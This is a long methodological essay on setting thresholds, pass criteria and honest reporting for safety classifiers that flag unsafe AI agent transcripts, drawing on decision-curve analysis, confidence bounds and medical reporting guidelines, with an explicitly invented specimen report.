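F1 already puts a price on misses, though the developer never chooses it. A threshold implies a price because an item exactly at the threshold could go either way. If the item has a probability p of being unsafe, the expected cost of leaving it alone is p times the cost of a miss, and the expected cost of flagging it is 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when a miss costs (1 − p)/p false alarms. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1, F*, so the price is

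(1 − F*/2) / (F*/2) = (2 − F*)/F*.

| Best F1 | Threshold | Price of one miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |

The weight that F1 implicitly gives a miss, relative to a false alarm, depends on how well the detector works and how common unsafe items are, not on how much harm a miss does. In the example with two bell curves, the best F1 was 0.74 at a 25% base rate and 0.32 at 1%, so the implied weight of a miss rises from 1.7 false alarms to about 5.2.

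Some developers use the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall. The threshold that maximizes F2 is one fifth of the best achievable F2, so a miss counts as much as 5.25 false alarms when the best F2 is 0.8 and as much as 24 when it is 0.2. These weights are higher than under F1, but they still depend on the quality of the detector.

Medical statisticians have argued for years that choosing a threshold should start with the harm of each kind of error. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) reject the ideas that risk groups are more useful than continuous risks, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data alone, and that the threshold is part of the model. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or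 suffer severe illness, which they put at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for unnecessary surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, 16 times the harm of unnecessary surgery, so the threshold should be 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%.

The threshold with the fewest errors in their data was 31%. The published rates imply these results for 1,000 patients, 410 of whom have cancer:

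| Threshold | Cancers missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 0.77 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 0.84 |

Lowering the threshold from 31% to 6% finds 41 more cancers and causes about 141 more false alarms. Using the stated values, the benefit is 41 × 80 = 3,280 and the harm is 141 × 5 = 705. But F1 falls by more than 6 points, so a developer with a 5-point tolerance would reject the threshold that is better for patients.

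Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for costs are rarely available and may not apply in another place or time, so they suggest asking for a sensible range. People who can't assign a cost to a missed cancer can often give upper and lower limits on how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. The evaluator then reports results across the range of thresholds those limits imply.

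### Ten thousand transcripts

The ten-step detector caught 14 of 15 unsafe transcripts and flagged 3 of 45 safe ones. If these rates held in a deployment where 1% of transcripts were unsafe, then out of 10,000 transcripts the detector would catch about 93 of the 100 unsafe ones and falsely flag 660 of the 9,900 safe ones. F1 would be 0.22, and only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

A company that handles 10,000 transcripts a month could tolerate that. At three minutes an alarm, checking all 753 would take 38 hours, about a week of one person's time. A provider with 10 million transcripts a day would have 660,000 false alarms a day and could not check them by hand. It might still use the detector to choose which transcripts to send to a slower, more accurate classifier, which would then process less than 8% of the traffic. If each alarm stopped the agent automatically, one legitimate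 task in 15 would fail, and many customers would leave. The seven misses might be acceptable if the unsafe transcripts contained rude language, but not if they contained stolen passwords.

Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, expresses such judgements as a number. It subtracts the false alarms from the true positives after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = (TP − w × FP) / N,

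where N is the number of items and w is the cost of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a catch. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, each with its own w, and compares the detector with flagging everything and flagging nothing.

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. The detector does better if its 93 catches are worth more than its 660 false alarms, which means that one catch must be worth more than about 7 false alarms. Flagging everything would also catch the 7 missed transcripts but would add 9,240 false alarms, so it beats the detector only if one catch is worth more than about 1,320 false alarms. If a catch is worth between 7 and 1,320 false alarms, an operator is better off with the detector than with either extreme, even though its F1 is only 0.22.

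We can use the same reasoning to choose k. The table below gives the expected results for 10,000 transcripts, under the assumptions of the earlier sweep of k. The last column compares each k with the next stricter one.

| k | Unsafe caught, of 100 | False alarms | F1 | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 83 | 127 | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 95 | 695 | 0.21 | 48 |
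| 2 | 99 | 2,613 | 0.07 | 436 |

F1 is highest at k = 5, which misses 38 of the 100 unsafe transcripts. An operator who would accept 100 false alarms to catch one more unsafe transcript should choose k = 3, even though F1 is 49 points lower there. An operator who would accept only two should stay at k = 5.

The rates in this example are uncertain. The 95% intervals from the fold run from 1 to 30 misses and from about 230 to 1,770 false alarms per 10,000 transcripts, so an operator would need a larger test before relying on the break-even points.

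### Rankings and costs

Someone choosing among several detectors might not need a tolerance if the same one ranks first at every plausible setting. Ranking detectors also takes less data than measuring their scores exactly, because detectors tested on the same items share much of the sampling error. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Samples of about 100 items per benchmark gave nearly the same ranking by macro-F1, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99, and leaving out any one benchmark did not change the order.

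But a stable ranking can put the wrong system first. Hu measures the cost of a moderator as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the share of harmful items missed, and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. OLMo-2-7B ranked fourth of the five main models on macro-F1 because it missed 54% of harmful items. It flagged only 10% of harmless ones, however, and Hu finds that it is the preferred model when no more than 5% of content is harmful. Raising λ to 10 favours models that miss less.

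The published error rates are enough to recalculate the losses for particular cases. The table gives the loss per 100 items, measured in units of one false alarm, and includes the option of flagging nothing. The main ranking excludes Qwen2.5-32B, because its runs used mixed numerical precision, and gpt-4.1-mini, because it served only as a reference.

| | Macro-F1 | Half harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 10 |
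|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 17.4 | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.843 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Flag nothing | – | 50.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |

Gemma leads the main ranking on macro-F1, but its weighted error is more than twice OLMo's when 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally. When λ is 10, Gemma's weighted error is lower than OLMo's. Gpt-4.1-mini makes fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo, so its weighted error is lower at any base rate and any λ. OLMo can therefore have the lowest weighted error only if gpt-4.1-mini is excluded from the comparison.

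The last row shows that flagging nothing is better than using any of these models when 5% of content is harmful and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. With that option included, OLMo is never the best choice, because it beats Qwen2.5-7B only when πλ/(1 − π) is below 0.19 and beats flagging nothing only when that value is above 0.21. The best of the candidate models can therefore still be worse than flagging nothing.

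Ferrer builds this check into the metric by dividing the detector's expected cost by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, flagging everything or flagging nothing. If the result is above 1, the operator would do better to ignore the detector. At 5% harmful content, OLMo's result is 2.4 with λ at 1 and 0.73 with λ at 10. Ferrer prefers this normalized cost to net benefit because 1 means the same thing in every application. The formula can also use the base rate expected in deployment, even if the test set has a different one.

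These models may raise fewer false alarms on real traffic than the table suggests, because one of the seven benchmarks consists of prompts designed to provoke them. The error rates also depend on the wording of the test. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, all involving Gemma or OLMo, the model switched from mainly raising false alarms to mainly missing harm, or the reverse. An operator who chose OLMo for its few false alarms could lose that advantage by making a trivial edit to the prompt.

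### A false-alarm budget with a minimum recall

Many operators cannot put a number on the harm from a miss, but they know how many alarms their staff can check. They can set a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum recall, as Gao did for his monitors. Both are easy to explain. Recall is measured only on unsafe items and the false alarm rate only on safe ones, so the operator can test them separately, and neither depends on the share of unsafe items in the test set.

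The budget should start from the workload. Suppose staff can check 250 alarms for every 10,000 transcripts and the operator wants to catch at least 80% of unsafe ones. In the table for the ten-step detector, k = 4 produces 210 alarms (83 genuine and 127 false) with a recall of 0.83, so it meets both requirements. If staff could check only 100 alarms, k = 5 would be the only setting in the table within their capacity, but its recall of 0.62 is too low, so the operator would have to improve the detector or hire more reviewers.

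Fixed limits can give poor results near the boundary. With a limit of 200 alarms, the operator would have to reject k = 4 for exceeding it by 10 alarms and use k = 5, which makes 21 fewer catches per 10,000 transcripts. Expected cost avoids this by trading one error against the other continuously. But it gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, which can be wrong because reviewers who fall behind may start dismissing alarms without reading them, and then recall falls too.

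For most safety classifiers, a capacity limit combined with a minimum recall is probably the best basis for a pass mark, because capacity is easier to know than the harm from a miss. Estimating the total harm from errors, using a range of values for the harm from each miss, is a useful check on whether these limits are sensible. An F1 tolerance can still serve as a warning during development, but it shouldn't determine whether the detector is deployed.

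### Turning a floor into a test

A detector that catches 14 of 15 unsafe transcripts has a measured recall of 0.93, but this does not show that it meets a floor of 0.80. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its recall is 0.72, even if the settings had been fixed beforehand. With 3 false alarms in 45 safe transcripts, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 16%. For every setting that someone could plausibly use, the test has to compare both bounds with their limits.

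1. Write down the minimum recall and the maximum false-alarm rate, with the reasons for them.
2. List the settings that tuning might have chosen or that operators can select.
3. Collect new labelled items that played no part in training or tuning.
4. Calculate the lower bound on recall and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at each of those settings.
5. Accept the detector only if every bound is within its limit.

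The fourth step can be much shorter for settings like t and k. Raising either one can remove alarms but never add any, so recall is lowest at the strictest combination and the false-alarm rate is highest at the most lenient one. If recall passes at the strictest combination and the false-alarm rate passes at the most lenient, every combination between them passes. This shortcut doesn't work for F1, because misses and false alarms move in opposite directions, so the lowest F1 can occur anywhere on the grid.

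The smallest possible test is one with no errors. As with random draws of settings, 59 independent unsafe items without a miss support a claim of at least 95% recall, at one-sided 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. In the same way, 299 safe items without a false alarm support a rate of at most 1%. Allowing some errors requires more items:

| Errors allowed | Unsafe items needed for 95% recall | Safe items needed for a 1% false-alarm rate |
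|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The developer has to choose the row before testing, because adding items after each miss would give a weak detector several chances to pass.

The error-free test needs few items but is hard to pass. A detector with a true recall of 98%, well above the requirement, has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 items. The same detector has a 70% chance of passing a test with 181 items and up to 4 misses allowed. A developer who expects some misses should therefore plan for the larger test.

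Unsafe transcripts are usually harder to find than safe ones. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 59 from random traffic means labelling about 5,900. Developers often write unsafe examples instead, which takes much less work, but the result then applies only to attacks like the ones they thought of. Transcripts from the same task also provide less information than independent ones. With five transcripts per task and the modest correlation assumed earlier, the number needed rises from 59 to roughly 83.

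Passing both tests without errors also gives a lower bound for F1. At a 1% base rate, a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% give an F1 of 0.65. A detector with a lower F1 must fail to meet at least one of those limits, so it would pass both tests at most 5% of the time. At a 25% base rate, the same limits give an F1 of 0.96.

### When a difference is not significant

A statistically non-significant difference in F1 between two settings does not show that they perform equally well, though developers sometimes conclude that it does. A significance test measures how inconsistent the data are with the assumption of no difference. If the sample is small, the result will usually be non-significant even when the settings differ.

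Suppose setting A catches every unsafe transcript and setting B misses one in ten, so B's recall is 10 points lower. The usual test for paired results counts the transcripts on which the settings disagree. Here the disagreements all favor A, and at least six are needed for a significant difference at the 5% level. A fold with 15 unsafe transcripts would have 1.5 on average, and the probability of six or more is about 0.2%, so the difference in recall would almost never be significant. Collecting fewer transcripts would make a significant difference even less likely, so treating a non-significant result as evidence of robustness creates an incentive to collect less data.

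To support a claim that B is good enough, the developer has to start by assuming that it is not. They choose a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss for the deployment, and assume that B is worse than A by at least that much. They then look for evidence against this assumption. B is non-inferior to A if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on B minus A is above the negative of the margin. To show that the two are equivalent, the developer must also rule out that B is better by more than the margin.

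The earlier comparison of the tuned setting with a more cautious one, on 60 transcripts, gave a 95% interval of −13 to +16 points for the difference in F1. The difference isn't significant, because the interval contains zero. But the interval also includes a loss of 13 points, so the comparison doesn't show that the cautious setting is within 5 points of the tuned one.

Supporting that claim would take more data. The standard error of the difference was about 7.5 points with 60 transcripts, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the two settings were truly equal, the developer would need about 840 transcripts for an 80% chance of showing that the cautious setting is no more than 5 points worse, and about 1,160 for the same chance of showing that the two are within 5 points of each other. A 2-point margin would require just over six times as many transcripts in each case.

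A large sample creates the opposite problem. With a million transcripts, a difference of a tenth of a point in F1 could be statistically significant but too small to matter. Comparing the whole interval with the margin avoids both problems.

A non-inferiority test also needs a fixed reference version. If each new version may be 2 points worse than the last, five updates could lower recall by 10 points without failing any comparison. The developer can prevent this by always comparing with the original version, or by requiring every version to pass the absolute limits on recall and false alarms.

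## How to report a sensitivity analysis without claiming too much

Most people who rely on a detector will see only a written account of its tests. The claim "F1 was robust to the choice of threshold" could describe a test of three thresholds on the tuning fold or of a full grid on new transcripts. Readers can tell which only if the developer states which thresholds were tested and on what data.

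### What a reader needs to know

1. The number of unsafe and safe items in each split, and how many separate tasks or sources they came from.
2. The data on which the developer chose the settings, the measure they maximized and the number of combinations they tried.
3. The range of each setting in the sweep, the reason for it, and whether the developer fixed it before seeing any results.
4. The misses and false alarms at every combination, including a note of any that failed to run.
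5. Every use of the test set, including tests of earlier versions of the detector.
6. The performance floor, and when the developer fixed it.
7. The settings, sources and kinds of attack that nobody tested.

The second item helps readers judge how much the choice of threshold may have inflated the F1 score. Readers will discount the score if they know that the threshold was the best of 190 combinations on 15 unsafe transcripts, but they have no reason to if they read only "we used a threshold of 0.70."

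Counts are more useful than F1 scores because readers can recalculate from them. Once the totals are known, two counts describe each combination of t and k, so 380 counts cover the whole search. An operator can use them to calculate the expected false alarms at their own base rate or apply their own weight to misses.

### Guidelines from medicine

Medical researchers have written rules for much of this reporting. In *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, Arredondo Montero (2025) reviews threshold overfitting, in which researchers derive a diagnostic threshold and evaluate it on the same data. He finds that they seldom acknowledge the problem. Reviewers who rate studies for bias often miss it because they take the presence of a threshold as a sign that it was chosen in advance.

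He proposes five safeguards. Researchers should declare whether they fixed the threshold beforehand, justify it, validate it on independent data and report performance across thresholds, and reviewers should apply the tools for rating bias more strictly. These recommendations come from a narrative review, not from a trial of whether they work, but the first four suit safety classifiers well. However, they don't mention changing several settings together. A table of results for every t at k = 3 would satisfy the fourth safeguard but wouldn't show the fall in F1 when t and k both rise.

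STARD-AI, a guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, appeared in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires researchers to define and explain each cut-off, and to distinguish cut-offs fixed in advance from exploratory ones. They must also report the confusion matrix, confidence intervals and sample sizes, and state whether the share of positives matches what they would expect in use. The checklist covers "any analyses of variability" but doesn't require a sweep, a count of the combinations tried or a minimum level of performance. A completed checklist can still expose gaps, as in one study's copy, which leaves the line on sample size blank.

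*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. Its most useful item for small validation folds requires researchers to report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, such as hyperparameter tuning. Researchers must also explain how they identified thresholds, and either say where to find the study protocol or state that they didn't prepare one. No item calls for results at other thresholds. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, so researchers can complete every item and still have a poor detector.

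A report on a safety classifier also needs to state the version of the underlying model and whether anyone rewrote attacks to get past the detector. Neither checklist was written for a test that people try to defeat, or for one that reads the activations of a model someone else keeps updating.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of detectors for AI-written posts about disasters, gives a fuller example of how to run the test itself. Zhou and Zhan chose thresholds on 6,000 texts from 42 disasters and applied them unchanged to 12,000 texts from nine other disasters. For one detector, they also trained a new final layer on one group of disasters, chose among 312 configurations on a second, and set the threshold on a third.

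They report two figures that other papers often confuse. The retrained detector's recall was 40.0% when read off the test set's curve at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a frozen threshold, which is what an operator would experience, its recall was 28.1% at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The threshold was meant to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, but it was much stricter on new disasters. For the original version of the same detector, it was more lenient than intended, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

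The protocol has limits as a template for sensitivity analysis. It sets maximum false-alarm rates but no minimum recall, and its three threshold rules give a few operating points rather than a range of thresholds around each one. Its positives, the AI-written posts, all came from one language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

When a report lacks a minimum acceptable score, an outside standard can supply one. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes a classifier that determines whether a defibrillator should shock a patient. Before seeing test results, the researchers kept only the thresholds whose worst-case sensitivity on validation data met the American Heart Association's requirement, then picked the one with the highest specificity. They also disclose that they revised the procedure to average predictions within each recording, matching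 the test protocol, which moved the threshold from 0.62 to 0.70 and widened the margin over the requirement from 0.04 to 0.21 percentage points. Reporting the margin shows readers how little sensitivity could drop before the detector failed the requirement.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested whether a predictor's confidence was accurate for agents absent from its training data. The predictor stops a coding agent's run once success or failure looks nearly certain. Cao chose the sweep's four thresholds and a pass rule in advance, and checked that the stored scores reproduced all 44,901 earlier decision records at the original threshold. If a threshold left too few decisions to judge, the result was "not evaluable".

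On a second benchmark, the predictor never declared success for one of the agents under study, so it made no false declarations either. Cao recorded this result as indeterminate, which prevents the common mistake of presenting it as clean. The audit also did not meet its own criterion for a general problem across agents, and the paper claims only two agent-specific errors on the first benchmark.

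### A specimen report for the ten-step detector

I invented the report below, including all its numbers. The test-set counts follow from the step probabilities assumed in the earlier sweeps and are rounded to whole transcripts.

| Data | Unsafe | Safe | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fold | 15 | 45 | 12 | Choosing t and k |
| Test set, same source | 60 | 180 | 240 | One sweep, after fixing the settings, ranges and limits |
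| New source, another agent | 40 | 120 | 160 | One test at the frozen settings |

The detector selects transcripts for a slower classifier that can process about 15% of traffic. Before opening the test set, the developer therefore capped the false-alarm rate at 15%, and also required a recall of at least 0.80. The one-sided 95% confidence bounds must meet both limits.

The developer tried 190 combinations of t and k on the validation fold and kept the one with the highest F1, t = 0.70 and k = 3. With those settings, the detector caught 14 of the 15 unsafe transcripts and flagged 3 of the 45 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.875. When the developer repeated the selection inside five-fold cross-validation, the detector caught 13 unsafe transcripts and flagged 4 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.81. Across many different splits, the chosen t ranged from 0.60 to 0.80 and the chosen k from 2 to 4, so the sweep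 covers those ranges.

Changing one setting at a time on the test set gave these results:

| Change | t | k | Caught, of 60 | False alarms, of 180 | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3 | 57 | 13 | 0.877 (0.80 to 0.92) |
| Lower t | 0.60 | 3 | 60 | 58 | 0.674 (0.59 to 0.75) |
| Raise t | 0.80 | 3 | 44 | 2 | 0.830 (0.74 to 0.89) |
| Lower k | 0.70 | 2 | 59 | 48 | 0.707 (0.62 to 0.78) |
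| Raise k | 0.70 | 4 | 50 | 2 | 0.893 (0.82 to 0.94) |

The intervals use the earlier Wilson calculation for F1, which *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) calls the Wilson indirect method.

At the tuned setting, the lower bound on recall is 0.876 and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 11.2%, so the detector meets both limits. Raising k to 4 gives the highest F1 in the table, but the lower bound on recall drops to 0.73, which is below the limit. The developer did not switch to k = 4 after seeing its F1, because choosing k from the test results would have turned the test set into a second validation fold.

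The joint sweep covers all nine combinations of the three values of t and the three of k. On a heat map with t increasing down the side and k increasing to the right, F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.89 form a band from the top right corner through the centre to the bottom left. F1 drops to 0.52 in the top left corner, where both settings are lenient, and to 0.65 in the bottom right, where both are strict.

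The worst combination is t = 0.60 with k = 2. It catches all 60 unsafe transcripts but flags 112 of the 180 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.517 (0.44 to 0.59). The strictest combination raises no false alarms but misses 31 unsafe transcripts. Of the nine combinations, only the tuned setting and t = 0.80 with k = 2 meet both limits. The developer had not named the second one beforehand and would need to test it again. Operators should therefore not be able to change t or k.

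On transcripts from another agent, the detector with frozen settings caught 29 of 40 unsafe transcripts and flagged 22 of 120 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.637 (0.52 to 0.74), and it failed both limits. The best combination of settings for the new agent, chosen with hindsight, reaches 0.711, so retuning could recover at most about 7 of the 24 points lost.

The developer did not test the detector at values of t between the three listed, with later versions of the scoring model, or on attacks rewritten to evade it. The results show that the detector met its limits at t = 0.70 and k = 3 on new transcripts from the source used for tuning. It is sensitive to both settings and is not suitable for the second agent.

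### Matching the sentence to the test

The claim in the example is justified because it rests on results from a fresh test set. Other study designs justify different wording. In this table, x and y stand for measured results.

| Design | Strongest sentence it supports | Common sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, validation fold | "On the items used for tuning, F1 fell by at most x points when one setting moved within its stated range and the others stayed at their tuned values." | "The detector is robust to its hyperparameters." |
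| Joint, validation fold | "On the items used for tuning, no combination in the stated grid had an F1 below x." | "Operators can safely choose any setting in this range." |
| Joint, fresh test set | "On new items from the same source, the lowest measured F1 in the stated grid was x, and these combinations met the limits fixed beforehand." | "The detector will perform this well in deployment." |
| Frozen, new sources | "At settings fixed beforehand, recall was x and the false-alarm rate was y on each source named here." | "The threshold generalizes to unseen data." |

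The test in each row supports a different claim, so a later test does not replace the one above it. A frozen test on ten new sources provides no evidence about neighbouring settings because it uses only one setting, and a joint sweep on a fresh test set provides no evidence about new sources. A developer who wants to make both claims has to run both tests.

*Not Worth Another Token* (2026) shows how to word the results of a small test. It varied the thresholds of five methods that discard less useful material from an AI research agent's searches, trying at least five values per method and changing nothing else. For each method, it reports the unbroken range around the published threshold in which quality stayed within 2%. Because the test used ten queries, the paper describes the result as "local stability", not as a new ranking of the methods. Reporting the range is also more informative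 than calling a method "robust", because readers can check whether their own threshold falls inside it.

*Position* (2026), which examines whether published benchmark results support claims of state-of-the-art performance, uses broader wording. It varied one threshold at a time, keeping the others at their defaults, and concludes that the findings "do not depend on specific threshold choices". The sweeps support that conclusion for changes to a single threshold, but only a joint test could show that it holds when several change together. The paper also acknowledges that the failure rates of the individual checks changed substantially, even though the overall rate of fragile claims stayed steady.

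### How true statements mislead

A developer who chooses the range after the sweep can make F1 look more stable than it is. In the specimen, if they dropped t = 0.60 and k = 2 and reported only changes to one setting, three F1 scores would remain, 0.830, 0.877 and 0.893. They could then truthfully write that F1 varied by only 6 points, although it varies by 38 points over the full grid. A narrow range around the peak can mislead in the same way, even if the developer fixed it in advance.

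If a report gives F1 without recall and the false-alarm rate, readers may not notice that a detector flags nearly everything. One language model that Zhou and Zhan used as a judge had a recall of 99.7% at its balanced threshold, but it also flagged 99.8% of human posts. Half of the texts were positive, so its F1 was about 0.67, the same as it would have been if the model had flagged every post.

*Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) avoids this by publishing all four counts. The researchers tested a classifier of CT images on 242 slices with lesions and 567 without. One version scored every slice below the default threshold of 0.5, so it flagged nothing. The researchers then chose new thresholds on validation data to keep sensitivity at 90% or more. On the test data, the same version found every lesion, but its specificity was between 0.5% and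 1.1%. At 0.5% specificity, F1 would be 0.46, almost the same as if the classifier had flagged every slice. If the paper had reported only sensitivity, the new threshold would have seemed to fix the problem completely.

An average over datasets can hide a single failure. If F1 is 0.88 on nine datasets and 0.20 on a tenth, the average is still 0.81. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on detecting attacks against language models, uses one threshold for all datasets. It also calculates the threshold at which each dataset would have a 1% false-alarm rate, and reports the standard deviation of the differences between these thresholds and the common one. This check is helpful, but a small standard deviation can also hide one bad dataset, so a report should list the result for each.

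Readers can easily miss that a setting was never tested. If a paper varies the threshold but never mentions the window length or the prompt wording, readers may assume those settings don't matter, when the developer may not have tried them. One sentence naming the settings that were held fixed prevents this misunderstanding, and it can be included even when there is no money for further tests.

### Is full reporting too expensive?

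Parts of this checklist take a lot of work for one detector, and developers can reasonably object to that. The specimen needed 400 labelled transcripts beyond the validation fold, and a sweep of training settings could take months of computation. But for much of the checklist, developers only have to write down what they already know, such as how many combinations they tried and which data they used.

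Rechecking thresholds on existing data can also take little work. *CARE-X* (2026), which describes a model that reads X-ray images, discloses that the model's thresholds were chosen on the same 1,047 images used to evaluate it. The study then repeated the choice inside three-fold cross-validation for four conditions, and no sensitivity or specificity changed by more than 0.038. It left out a fifth condition, misplaced tubes and lines, because there were only 38 positive cases. That was sensible and openly stated, but choosing thresholds on the evaluation data tends to inflate scores most when there are so few positives, so the reassuring result does not cover the condition that most needed checking.

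When a full grid would take too much computation, a sample of the combinations can provide some of the same information. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, found that running about 20% of the combinations was enough, on average, to estimate how strongly each decision affected the results. One of their methods takes each option of each decision in turn, so every option is tested. However, they were trying to find the influential decisions, not the worst combination.

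A more serious objection is that published thresholds might help attackers. Developers can give the exact values to an auditor and publish the counts, the size of each threshold change and the share of items that change reclassified.

With few positives, more tables would add little, because every interval is wide. A minimum version should still give the counts in each split, the number of combinations tried, the errors at the tuned setting, a cross-validated result that repeats the tuning, and the errors at the strictest and most lenient corners. It should also say which limits the data cannot test. Even if a detector caught all 15 unsafe transcripts in an untouched test set, the lower bound on its recall would be only 0.82. A required recall of 0.90 would then be "not evaluable", whatever the result. For the ten-step detector before its larger test, a minimum report could read as follows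 (again with invented numbers):

> The detector flags a transcript when at least 3 steps score 0.70 or higher. We chose these settings from 190 combinations for their F1 on 60 transcripts (15 unsafe and 45 safe, from 12 tasks), where they gave 1 miss and 3 false alarms. When we repeated the selection inside cross-validation, we got 2 misses and 4 false alarms. On the same 60 transcripts, more lenient settings (at least 2 steps at 0.60 or higher) gave no misses and 28 false alarms, and stricter ones (at least 4 steps at 0.80 or higher) gave 8 misses and no false alarms. These data do not show that recall meets our minimum of 0.80. We had no separate test set and did not test other agents or attacks written to evade the detector.
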